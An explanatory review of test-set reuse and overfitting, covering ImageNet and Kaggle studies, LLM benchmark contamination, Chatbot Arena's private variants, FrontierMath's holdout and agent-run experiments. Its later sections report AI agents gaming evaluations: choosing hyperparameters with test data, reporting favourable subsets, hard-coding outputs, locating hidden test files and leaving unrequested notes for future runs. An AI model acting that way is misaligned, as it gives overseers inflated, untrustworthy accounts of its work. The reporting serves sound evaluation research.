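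The researchers found direct evidence that accuracy depends on which images are chosen. They asked paid workers which candidate images showed a given class and recorded the share of workers who selected each image. From the same pool, they assembled three correctly labeled ImageNet test sets with different average shares. Compared with the original test images, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set with a share of 0.73, fell by 3.2 points on the set with 0.85, and rose by 2.1 points on the set with 0.93. But the original images had a share of 0.71, so by this measure the first set should have been about equally hard. The selection share evidently doesn't capture everything that makes an image difficult, and the researchers leave the rest of the drop unexplained.

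### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The cleanest test for adaptive reuse needs new examples from exactly the same source, which nobody had set aside for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Kaggle routinely sets such examples aside. It splits a competition's test examples, usually at random, into a public part, which determines the scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. With a random split, both parts contain the same kind of data, so a systematic gap between the two scores suggests overfitting to the public part.

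*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private accuracy was mostly within 2 percentage points in either direction and centred on zero. The most popular of these had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public examples. If the labels were yes-or-no, a voting attack with that many submissions could have gained about 12 points, but the public and private scores were nearly identical, even among the top tenth of submissions.

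Five competitions had larger gaps, and all five had defects. In one, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts came from different kinds of data. Another had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from only seven people, so it had far fewer than 4,000 independent examples. The other three had a public or private part with 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, but they call for a broader investigation before anyone relies on that figure.

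There were signs of mild overfitting too. In one competition with 59,657 public examples, the best submissions scored about 1 point higher on the public part than on the private one. The researchers also calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the observed one. In the four largest competitions, improbably large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if teams gradually adapted to the public scores. However, similar models also produce clusters of unlikely gaps, and with hundreds of thousands of examples even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

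Small gaps between public and private scores can still reorder a leaderboard when many teams have almost the same score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later analysis of the platform's data, reports that the two scores generally move in parallel but vary considerably. In theory, a team could lead the public ranking for a month and finish last in the private one.

### Explanations for the lack of overfitting

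One explanation is that researchers pay attention only to clear improvements and so, in effect, run the Ladder by hand. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds limits to this protection on benchmarks that score several tasks at once. Its main theorem gives a range in which the test set must grow exponentially with the number of criteria to keep the best-so-far scores accurate. In its experiments on four collections of language-model results, an attacker used routers, programs that pick which model answers each question. Although the attacker saw only new overall records, or only results that no earlier submission had beaten on every task, the winning scores no longer predicted performance on held-out data.

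Another explanation is that most competing models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in all 2,145 pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62 percent.

Similarity matters because when two models make the same mistakes, their scores differ from their true accuracies by nearly the same amount, so testing the second adds hardly any chance of a misleading score. Suppose developers choose models in advance, each with a true accuracy of 75.6 percent, and want a 95 percent chance that every score on 50,000 images is within 1 percentage point of its model's true accuracy. The standard calculation allows them to test 257,397 models. Mania and colleagues' calculation, which accounts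 for similarity, allows about four times as many. They found similarly high agreement among the models in large automated searches on CIFAR-10.

Agreement between models also makes their rankings more reliable than their scores. When two equally good models agree on 85 percent of 50,000 images, the difference between their scores has a typical error of 0.17 percentage points. With 62 percent agreement, it would be 0.28.

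These figures cover models that developers chose without looking at the test scores. For developers who do use earlier scores to choose models, Mania and colleagues prove that enough similarity between models can raise the number a test set can reliably evaluate from about n to about n², where n is the number of test examples. Adding noise to the scores gives the same increase. The proof assumes that all the models an analyst might have tried are similar, which nobody can measure directly.

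A large number of labels also makes a benchmark harder to overfit. Feldman and colleagues point out that, in practice, the difficulty depends on how many images remain hard to classify and how many labels are still plausible for each. Their best attack on ImageNet therefore considered only the two labels that a trained model rated most likely for each image, which turned a problem with 1,000 classes into one with two. A follow-up, *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), settled how the worst-case gain depends on the number of classes. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 has only ten, and 40 of the Kaggle competitions used a ranking measure usually meant for yes-or-no problems.

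Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, offer a quantitative explanation. They measure how much a model could have learned from the test set by the length of the instructions needed to reproduce the model. The instructions must be long enough for an imagined referee, who knows everything about machine learning up to the day the test set was created and nothing later, to build a model that performs equally well. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough for that technique, because the referee already knows it. Batch normalisation was invented later and has to be explained, since it may have become popular because it raised test scores.

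The weights don't count towards the length, because the referee trains the model from new random starting weights. What counts is the recipe. If it takes k bits, the model is one of at most 2^k that the referee could have built without seeing the test set, so a version of the bound for a fixed list applies. With N test images, a measured error p̂, and a 95 percent chance of being right, the true error is at most the p that solves

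p = p̂ + √( 2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × (k + 16.6) / N )

The 16.6 allows for recipes of different lengths, up to 5,000 bits. The errors below use ImageNet's easier measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's top five guesses.

| Model | Measured error | Length of recipe | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, if the referee knows AlexNet | 4.49% | 426 bits | 7.39% |
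| ResNet-152, if not | 4.49% | 729 bits | 8.49% |
| DenseNet-264, if the referee knows AlexNet | 5.29% | 362 bits | 8.08% |
| DenseNet-264, if not | 5.29% | 741 bits | 9.55% |

Arora and Zhang think the referee may know AlexNet because its creators developed it on an earlier edition of the contest data. The lengths also depend on how many bits one counts for English text. The table uses one bit per character, and counting ten bits per word instead raises the limit for ResNet-152 from 7.39 to 7.89 percent. Either way, the limits are low enough to rule out severe overfitting of the ImageNet test images by these two models.

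### Why these results don't cover per-weight tuning

The image benchmarks and the large Kaggle competitions may have shown little overfitting because their test sets were big and people mostly saw one score at a time while searching. Neither condition held in the experiments that overfitted completely, where an optimiser tuned up to 50 million hyperparameters on 50 images.

The labels of ImageNet's 50,000 test images hold about 498,000 bits, more than a thousand times the length of the recipe for ResNet-152. The labels of 50 ten-class images hold only 166 bits, and the recipe for a tuned model would have to include its millions of decay strengths. Even with a 426-bit recipe, Arora and Zhang's formula would guarantee nothing for 50 images, because its limit on the error rate would be too high to be useful.

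Similarity between models doesn't protect against overfitting here, because separate weight decay strengths let a search reach very different sets of weights. Extra labels and a habit of waiting for clear improvements don't help either, because a gradient search uses the validation labels directly and follows every small gain.

Schneider and colleagues found that even ordinary tuning overfits more on small datasets. The Kaggle results are therefore good evidence that large test sets stay reliable after heavy use by people, but they are not evidence about gradient-based tuning on small validation sets.

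### Test questions in the training data

Language models train on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include benchmark questions with their answers. This differs from adaptive reuse because the model can store the answers in its weights. The developer may not know that this has happened.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for it with GSM8k, a collection of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, without any help from language models, and kept them private. They took care to make the two sets equally hard:

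- People who saw four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- Two language models whose training data were older than GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

The tests ran between April and July 2024. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no loss. With 1,205 problems and an accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error is 1.3 points, so a gap of one or two points could easily be chance, but a gap of 8 points is much larger than chance would explain.

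Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8k test problems, to check whether memorisation had caused the drops in accuracy. Models that were more likely to generate the text tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of one Mistral model were the most and least likely to do so, yet they lost similar amounts of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is only part of the cause. Developers may also have trained on data that resemble the benchmark, or picked the final version of a model by its GSM8k score, which would be ordinary overfitting of a validation set.

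These models could still reason despite having memorised some questions. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The researchers think it more likely that the strongest models had learned to solve such problems in general than that their developers had been unusually careful. As of June 2024, reported scores for the top models on GSM8k were above 95 percent, which leaves little room to distinguish between leading models today. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, and publication would end its use as a private check.

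A cheaper test keeps each question and changes only the numbers. According to *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), this increased logical errors by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B, 4 points for Mistral 7B and about 1 point for GPT-4o. Logical errors fell by 2 points for two other small models, including Phi-3 Mini. The Phi-3 Mini result seems to conflict with the losses Zhang and colleagues found across the Phi family. One possible reason is that a model can apply memorised solution steps to new numbers, in which case this test would miss some contamination.

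### What contamination does to rankings

If every model has seen the same questions, all the scores may rise together without changing the ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) examined this with 47 public models on four benchmarks, including GSM8k. It used answers to the original and reworded questions, which other researchers had released in 2024.

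Rewording a question can make it harder even for clean models, which have not been trained on the test questions. On one benchmark, rewording alone lowered clean models' scores by about 21 points. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean model's drop in score from the drop of each model under test. They checked the method on models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. The remaining drop averaged 18.7 points for these models and about −1 point for models trained only on legitimate data. The method failed to detect models trained on the reworded questions, but a comparison with entirely new questions did detect them.

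The 47 public models ranked almost the same on reworded questions as on the original ones (rank correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation, the ranking didn't change much until contamination raised some models' scores about 16 points more than others'. Among the public models, the median difference was zero, and only one case, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8k, reached that level.

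The result comes from models of the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 generation, which newer models have since overtaken. A correlation across 47 models of very different ability will be high even if a few neighbours swap places, and those swaps matter to someone choosing between the top two models. A stable ranking also doesn't help anyone who needs the score itself. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, notes the criticism that test scores give a distorted picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons between machines and people.

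A benchmark can also keep some of its questions private from the start. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several mental skills, has a public and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and the typical difference between them was smaller than the margin of error. No model did much better on the public part than on the private part. But the benchmark was new, so few developers could have trained on its public questions. The agreement mainly shows that the two parts are equally hard, which makes the private part useful later, when the public questions have spread.

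The effect can be large when a model has definitely seen the questions. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small language model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then answered all of them correctly, but only 74 percent of 100 fresh questions on the same skill. Before this training, it scored 62.5 percent on the public questions and 53 percent on the fresh ones. The public questions were therefore somewhat easier to begin with, and memorising accounted for about 16 points of the trained model's 26-point gap. The training also raised its score on the fresh questions by 21 points, so a contaminated model can have learned something real.

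Removing test questions from the training data no longer fully prevents contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes the newer risk that an AI agent with tools may retrieve benchmark material during the test.

### Choosing the best of many private variants

Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of language models, has no fixed set of questions. Users enter any request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A language model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64 percent of their direct comparisons, and one with a 10-point lead about 51 percent.

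In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested many variants of a model anonymously and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

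A developer who publishes the best of N scores gets an inflated result for the same reason as one who keeps the best of twenty coin-flipping classifiers. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They also submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

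Arena, the organiser, replied that the scores of the identical entries were within each other's margins of error. This is correct, since each margin was about 20 points. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will pick the higher one.

The main dispute is about the size of the effect. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The organisers objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution, so its assumed spread determined the result. The simulation also mixed up real differences in quality between variants with luck in the votes. Picking a better variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark, so only the gain from lucky votes is a bias.

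For that part, the organisers estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 identical entries will on average be about 14 points too high, or a little over two standard errors. The bias then shrinks as the released model collects new votes, because those votes did not influence which entry was chosen. An 11-point lead is small, but in the experiment with identical entries, four other models fell within a 17-point gap.

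New votes don't solve every problem with private testing. In April 2025 Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, customised for human preference, and the public received a different version. More votes would have made the experimental version's score more precise, but they would not have measured the public one. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the organisers as saying that Meta should have been clearer about the experimental version. They added the public version to the ranking and changed their rules.

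Willison also criticised the organisers' first response to Singh and colleagues for ignoring the scores that companies withdraw. Outsiders could use those scores to see how often a company's attempts fail. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena instead said it would let all companies test multiple variants. If a company tested more than ten in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

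Access to the site's data can also give some companies an advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all users' requests. When they trained a model on a mixture that contained 70 percent Arena data, it won 49.9 percent of comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, compared with 23.5 percent without such data. The organisers pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed requests judged by an AI model, so the result may not carry over to votes by people. The extra data brought little benefit on other kinds of task.

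Selecting the best result can inflate a score even without a public leaderboard. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers developers who tune a model's instructions or worked examples on benchmark questions and report the highest score. It calls the gap between that score and performance on fresh questions the winner's curse. This tuning doesn't require access to the model's weights, and readers may see only the inflated score.

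## The case for a sealed test set

Developers who tune a model usually want one number for how well it will do on new data. The argument for taking that number from a sealed test set, whose contents and scores have influenced no choice about the model, has four steps:

1. A score is sure to be unbiased only if the choice of model did not depend on the examples behind the score.
2. Tuning makes the choice depend on the validation set.
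3. For large-scale tuning, no known bound on the resulting bias is tight enough to correct the validation score.
4. Therefore some data must stay out of every choice.

The argument is sound when gradient descent tunes millions of hyperparameters. For smaller searches it has gaps.

### Independence between the model and its score

Dwork and colleagues explain that a holdout score supports a confidence interval because the model is independent of the holdout examples. Tuning hyperparameters on the holdout set destroys that independence, and so do less obvious uses of it, such as choosing input features or deciding when to stop training.

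A validation score can stay accurate even after heavy tuning. In most large Kaggle competitions, public scores stayed close to private ones even after thousands of submissions. But a validation score combines the model's true accuracy with some luck, and a developer can't separate the two from the score alone. A developer can trust the score from a sealed test set without further evidence because that set played no part in tuning.

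How much a tuned model depends on its validation set is also a matter of degree. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, AI agents developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. In one version of the experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model had beaten their best so far. On all eight tasks, they did as well on hidden data as agents that saw exact scores, or slightly better. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to the seventh improvement, so the final model can depend on the validation set through only about 24 bits.

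### Whether a bound can replace the test set

Step 3 of the argument fails for a search as restricted as that one. With 5,000 validation examples, the standard bound puts the true accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of the validation score at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh. A sharper version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, and the actual gaps were between 0 and 1.9 points. A developer who commits to such a protocol in advance can report the validation score with its margin, without using a test set.

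The margins widen quickly as more information gets through. If an agent passes on its whole strategy as a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the same kind of bound with 5,000 examples allows an error of about 20 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains bounds for optimised prompts that are tight enough to rule something out, by starting from a more informative guess about which prompts are likely.

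For millions of separate decay strengths, the bounds are vacuous. Even a useful bound limits the bias without estimating it. If a bound allows a gap of 5 points, the real gap may be anywhere up to 5 points, so subtracting 5 points from the validation score would often make the model look worse than it is.

### Would a large validation set be enough?

A large validation set often gives good results. Lorraine and colleagues compared seven ways of setting the hyperparameters of an LSTM on the full Penn Treebank, from grid search to gradient tuning of 1.7 million dropout rates. The seven methods ranked in the same order on validation perplexity as on test perplexity, so the validation set would have been enough to pick the best method.

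In the same results, only about a quarter of the validation gain from the 1.7 million dropout rates carried over to the test text, and nobody could have known this without the test set.

It is hard to know how large a validation set needs to be. The guarantee that covers every possible configuration requires 139 validation examples per on/off hyperparameter to keep the gap below 5 points, far more than many successful searches used. To find out whether 10,000 examples were enough for a particular search, a developer has to compare the validation score with a score on data outside that search. Past comparisons for similar searches are a reasonable substitute, but a new kind of search has none.

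### Would the data be better spent on tuning?

Examples held out for testing can't be used for tuning or training, and tuning many hyperparameters takes a lot of validation data. Lorraine and colleagues found that tuning a separate hyperparameter for each weight worked best when a large share of the data went to validation and the model was then retrained on the training and validation data combined.

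Setting aside 10,000 of 1 million examples for a test set hardly matters, but setting aside 1,000 of 2,000 takes half the data. When data are that scarce, nested resampling is the better choice. After the final measurement, a developer can also add the test examples to the training data and retrain. The test score, measured on the earlier model, usually slightly underestimates the new model's performance. The developer then needs fresh test examples for the next project.

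The objection is right for a developer who will use the tuned model whatever the test shows, because testing the model doesn't make it more accurate. But a developer can also use the test to decide whether to keep the tuning. In *MAGE* (2026), an automatic method rewrote a language model's instructions using 30 examples. The resulting prompts scored 34.0 percent on test questions, while the original prompt scored 62.4 percent. A developer who had used the test questions for tuning would have had no independent warning of this drop.

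### What sealing requires

The people and programs that make choices about the model must have no access to the test items, their labels or any scores on them. Hiding the labels alone isn't enough when the developer is an AI agent. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an agent may find a readable copy of the hidden files, or infer the hidden part from metadata, predictable patterns in how a program generated the test, or the scoring program's responses.

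The developer must also finalize the evaluation setup before anyone scores the model, including the weights, any prompt, the rule for turning outputs into answers and the measure of success. Choosing between accuracy and another measure after seeing both results is also selection on the test set.

A test set must be scored only a few times, and the feedback a developer gets matters as much as the number of scorings. The table applies the fixed-list bound to a test set of 10,000 examples at 95 percent confidence. The list includes every model the developer could submit, depending on the results they receive.

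| Use of the test set | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|
| One model | 1.4 |
| Ten models, all fixed in advance | 1.7 |
| Ten models, each designed after learning whether the earlier ones passed | 2.3 |
| Ten models, each designed after seeing the earlier ones' exact accuracy | 6.6 |

These are worst cases, and an ordinary developer would overfit the test set much less. They show why a test set stays reliable for longer when developers see only a pass-or-fail result, and Thresholdout relies on the same principle.

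Someone needs to record each time a model is scored on the test set and everyone who had access to the set, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it is still sealed. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of coding agents that each improved a program through repeated experiments. The researchers stored a digital fingerprint of each part of the data so they could detect any change, and logged every experiment in the same format. They still found that an agent had read the work of a parallel run through shared version history, and that agents had left notes for "future runs" without being asked.

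### How large the test set must be

For a single model fixed in advance and n test examples, the bound at 95 percent confidence is

margin = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

This holds at any accuracy. If the model is right about 90 percent of the time, the scores vary less, and a normal approximation gives a margin less than half as wide.

| Test examples | Margin at any accuracy | Approximate margin at 90% accuracy |
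|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 points | 8 points |
| 120 | 12 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples. A test set of 1,000 is large enough to show a drop from perfect validation accuracy to 60 percent test accuracy, but too small to show whether a new model is half a percentage point better than the old one. The margin is narrower for the difference between two similar models. On 10,000 examples, it is about 0.8 points if the models are both right or both wrong on 85 percent of them.

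### ARC-AGI's private sets

Competitions usually follow Kaggle in dividing the test set into a public and a private part. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, uses more than two parts. In its first two versions, a solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation and must work out the rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the hidden part of the second version has 120 semi-private tasks for intermediate scores during competitions and 120 private tasks for the final ranking. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in 2025, about 126 entries for every semi-private task. The best final score on the private tasks was 24 percent.

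ARC Prize also uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models. These models run on their makers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send them the questions. It requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, and it leaves web search off because a search could leak the tasks. It still acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time", and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It warns companies not to use its tests as a development tool. If it finds that someone has targeted the hidden tasks, it can remove the results, announce the removal and ban the offender.

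Other rules limit selective reporting. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run instead of an average or the best of several. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public, and sponsors can't delay publication. The rule sets no deadline for models that a company tests but never releases, so the public may not learn how many variants the company tested before the published one.

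ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores. For outside submissions that it selects for verification on ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the two are within 3 percentage points of each other. This is strict for 120 tasks. A system that solves 40 percent of such tasks has a typical sampling error of about 4.5 points, so even a system that had not overfit would miss the range by chance about half the time, even if the public score had no noise.

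The allowed differences are 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, and 15 points for ARC-AGI-3, where they are harder. These differences illustrate a limit of any test set. A score measures performance on tasks like the ones in the set, and it would change if the tasks were harder or easier. Sealing prevents tuning from inflating the score, but it can't make the tasks representative of other kinds of tasks.

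### FrontierMath's holdout

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout, still in preparation, for which it would receive only the statements.

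Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about this arrangement. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and did not have it when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

An agreement not to train on the problems also leaves other uses open. A company that holds the problems and solutions could score versions of its model on them during development and choose the one that scores best, which would turn the test set into a validation set. Nothing in these accounts indicates that OpenAI did so, but outsiders can't check. The problem statements alone reveal less, although a company could still use them to decide which kinds of mathematics to train its models on.

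The holdout has only 50 problems, which gives a guaranteed margin of 19 points, so the holdout could reveal only a large advantage from seeing the solutions. Differences in method also complicate the comparison. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons why its results differed from OpenAI's, including a stronger set-up inside OpenAI, more computing time and a different subset of problems (180 against 290).

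The current version of FrontierMath dates from 12 June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset. The update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Secrecy probably makes such errors last longer, because far fewer people can look for them than in a public benchmark, though public problems also leak.

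### Agents that run their own experiments

AI agents can now run hundreds of experiments against a validation score without a person choosing each step. Researchers can check the outcome on data the agent never saw.

In MLE-bench, an agent builds models for 75 past Kaggle competitions and receives a simulated place on each leaderboard. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran eight parallel agents on 30 of these competitions for 72 hours, three times each. They split the labelled data once, using 80 percent for training, 10 percent for guiding the search and 10 percent for choosing the final model. A separate program scored every model, and the agents saw scores only on the search part. In a comparison version, the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores.

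The table gives the average percentile rank, which is 100 for first place on the leaderboard and 0 for last.

| Scoring method | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Separate program, fixed hidden data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With self-scoring, two more days of work brought no improvement. The hidden version kept improving, even though it gave up a fifth of the training data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stall under self-scoring to noise in the self-reported scores, such as lucky splits and bugs in the agents' scoring code, rather than to overfitting of a fixed validation set. They note that choosing the final model on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it on the fresh 10 percent. This supports the view that a validation set can stay useful through a long search if the agents see only scores. However, the protocol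 fixed the split, hid the labels and moved the scoring outside the agents all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. The researchers also expect that overfitting could become a problem with more computing power.

In earlier experiments, choosing an agent's final model by its test score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gain overstates the harm done by a poor validation score, because the best of many test scores is partly luck and the same test set then decided the medals. For this reason, the official MLE-bench leaderboard excludes submissions that used test-set feedback. *Pro² Agent* (2026) follows the same rule in its comparisons and reports a medal rate of 76.0 percent on all 75 competitions, from a single run with a 48-hour budget.

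Agents overfit easily when they can read the validation examples. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* reports runs in which agents had this access and researchers told them to pursue the validation score aggressively. Some of the tasks had small validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, which rewarded memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on hidden data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

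The researchers then gave a fresh agent only the training data and a 128-token description of each strategy. Its model fell clearly short of the original's validation score in all 38 overfitted cases, and in 6 of the other 64. Reproduction can therefore reveal overfitting without a test set, but a developer needs a second agent and an honest description. The researchers also relied on the hidden data to identify the 38 overfitted cases.

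*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents also misuse test data without being told to. In a pilot study, agents tried to improve published scientific models using the original code and data, including the test sets. In 5 of 12 tasks, an agent gamed the evaluation, for example by using test-set information to choose hyperparameters, reporting only a favourable part of the test set, or hard-coding the final outputs.

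For the main study, Zhong and colleagues repaired the code and data splits of 20 benchmarks and removed the test data from the agents' environment. For two benchmarks, they took a new validation set from the training data so that nobody would use the test set to choose a model. Each of four agents had eight GPUs and 12 hours. A separate agent then scored the submitted models, and another searched the logs for cheating and flagged no runs. This result is more credible because auditors from three model families had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot.

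The average improvement over the best published result ranged from 4.4 percent for Codex to 10.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the best published result, but the smallest of these gains was 1.1 percent. Since the researchers took the best of four agents by test score, the smallest gains could be luck. The averages for each agent aren't affected by this selection.

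*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* compared agents on a task with recordings of Quran recitation. Some agents looked clearly better than others on the data they had optimised on, but the difference disappeared on held-out data. The core method of the agent that had overfitted more in the earlier experiment worked better on new data, and that agent lost only because of one rare kind of failure.

### Optimised prompts

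Prompt optimisation tunes a language model's written instructions without changing its weights, often using a few dozen examples. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used GPT-5 to revise prompts for two smaller models over at most three rounds. They chose the best revision using 14 to 32 validation examples and held out 30 to 66 test examples. Across 17 optimised prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test examples, about two thirds as much. Test accuracy fell in 3 of the 12 cases where validation accuracy rose.

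A set of 24 examples is too small to distinguish good prompts from lucky ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy on 120 held-out examples differed by 8.34 percentage points. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) searched on 24 validation tasks, then tested on 500 tasks on new topics, where the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The improvement was real but smaller than on the validation tasks, and the paper attributes the gap to choosing among noisy scores on a small sample.

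*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found no such overfitting after 100 optimisation steps on 30 examples. But performance on those examples hardly changed after the first pass through them, and the method failed to learn wrong labels when the researchers supplied them. The method seems to have avoided overfitting because it could barely fit the examples, much as random search could barely fit with 200,704 hyperparameters.

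Showing the test items to the optimiser raises measured accuracy far more than choosing a lucky prompt does. In a separate check, Mitra and Mahmud gave the optimiser the test examples as feedback, and the resulting prompt scored 95.3 percent on them, compared with 73.4 percent when they withheld the examples.
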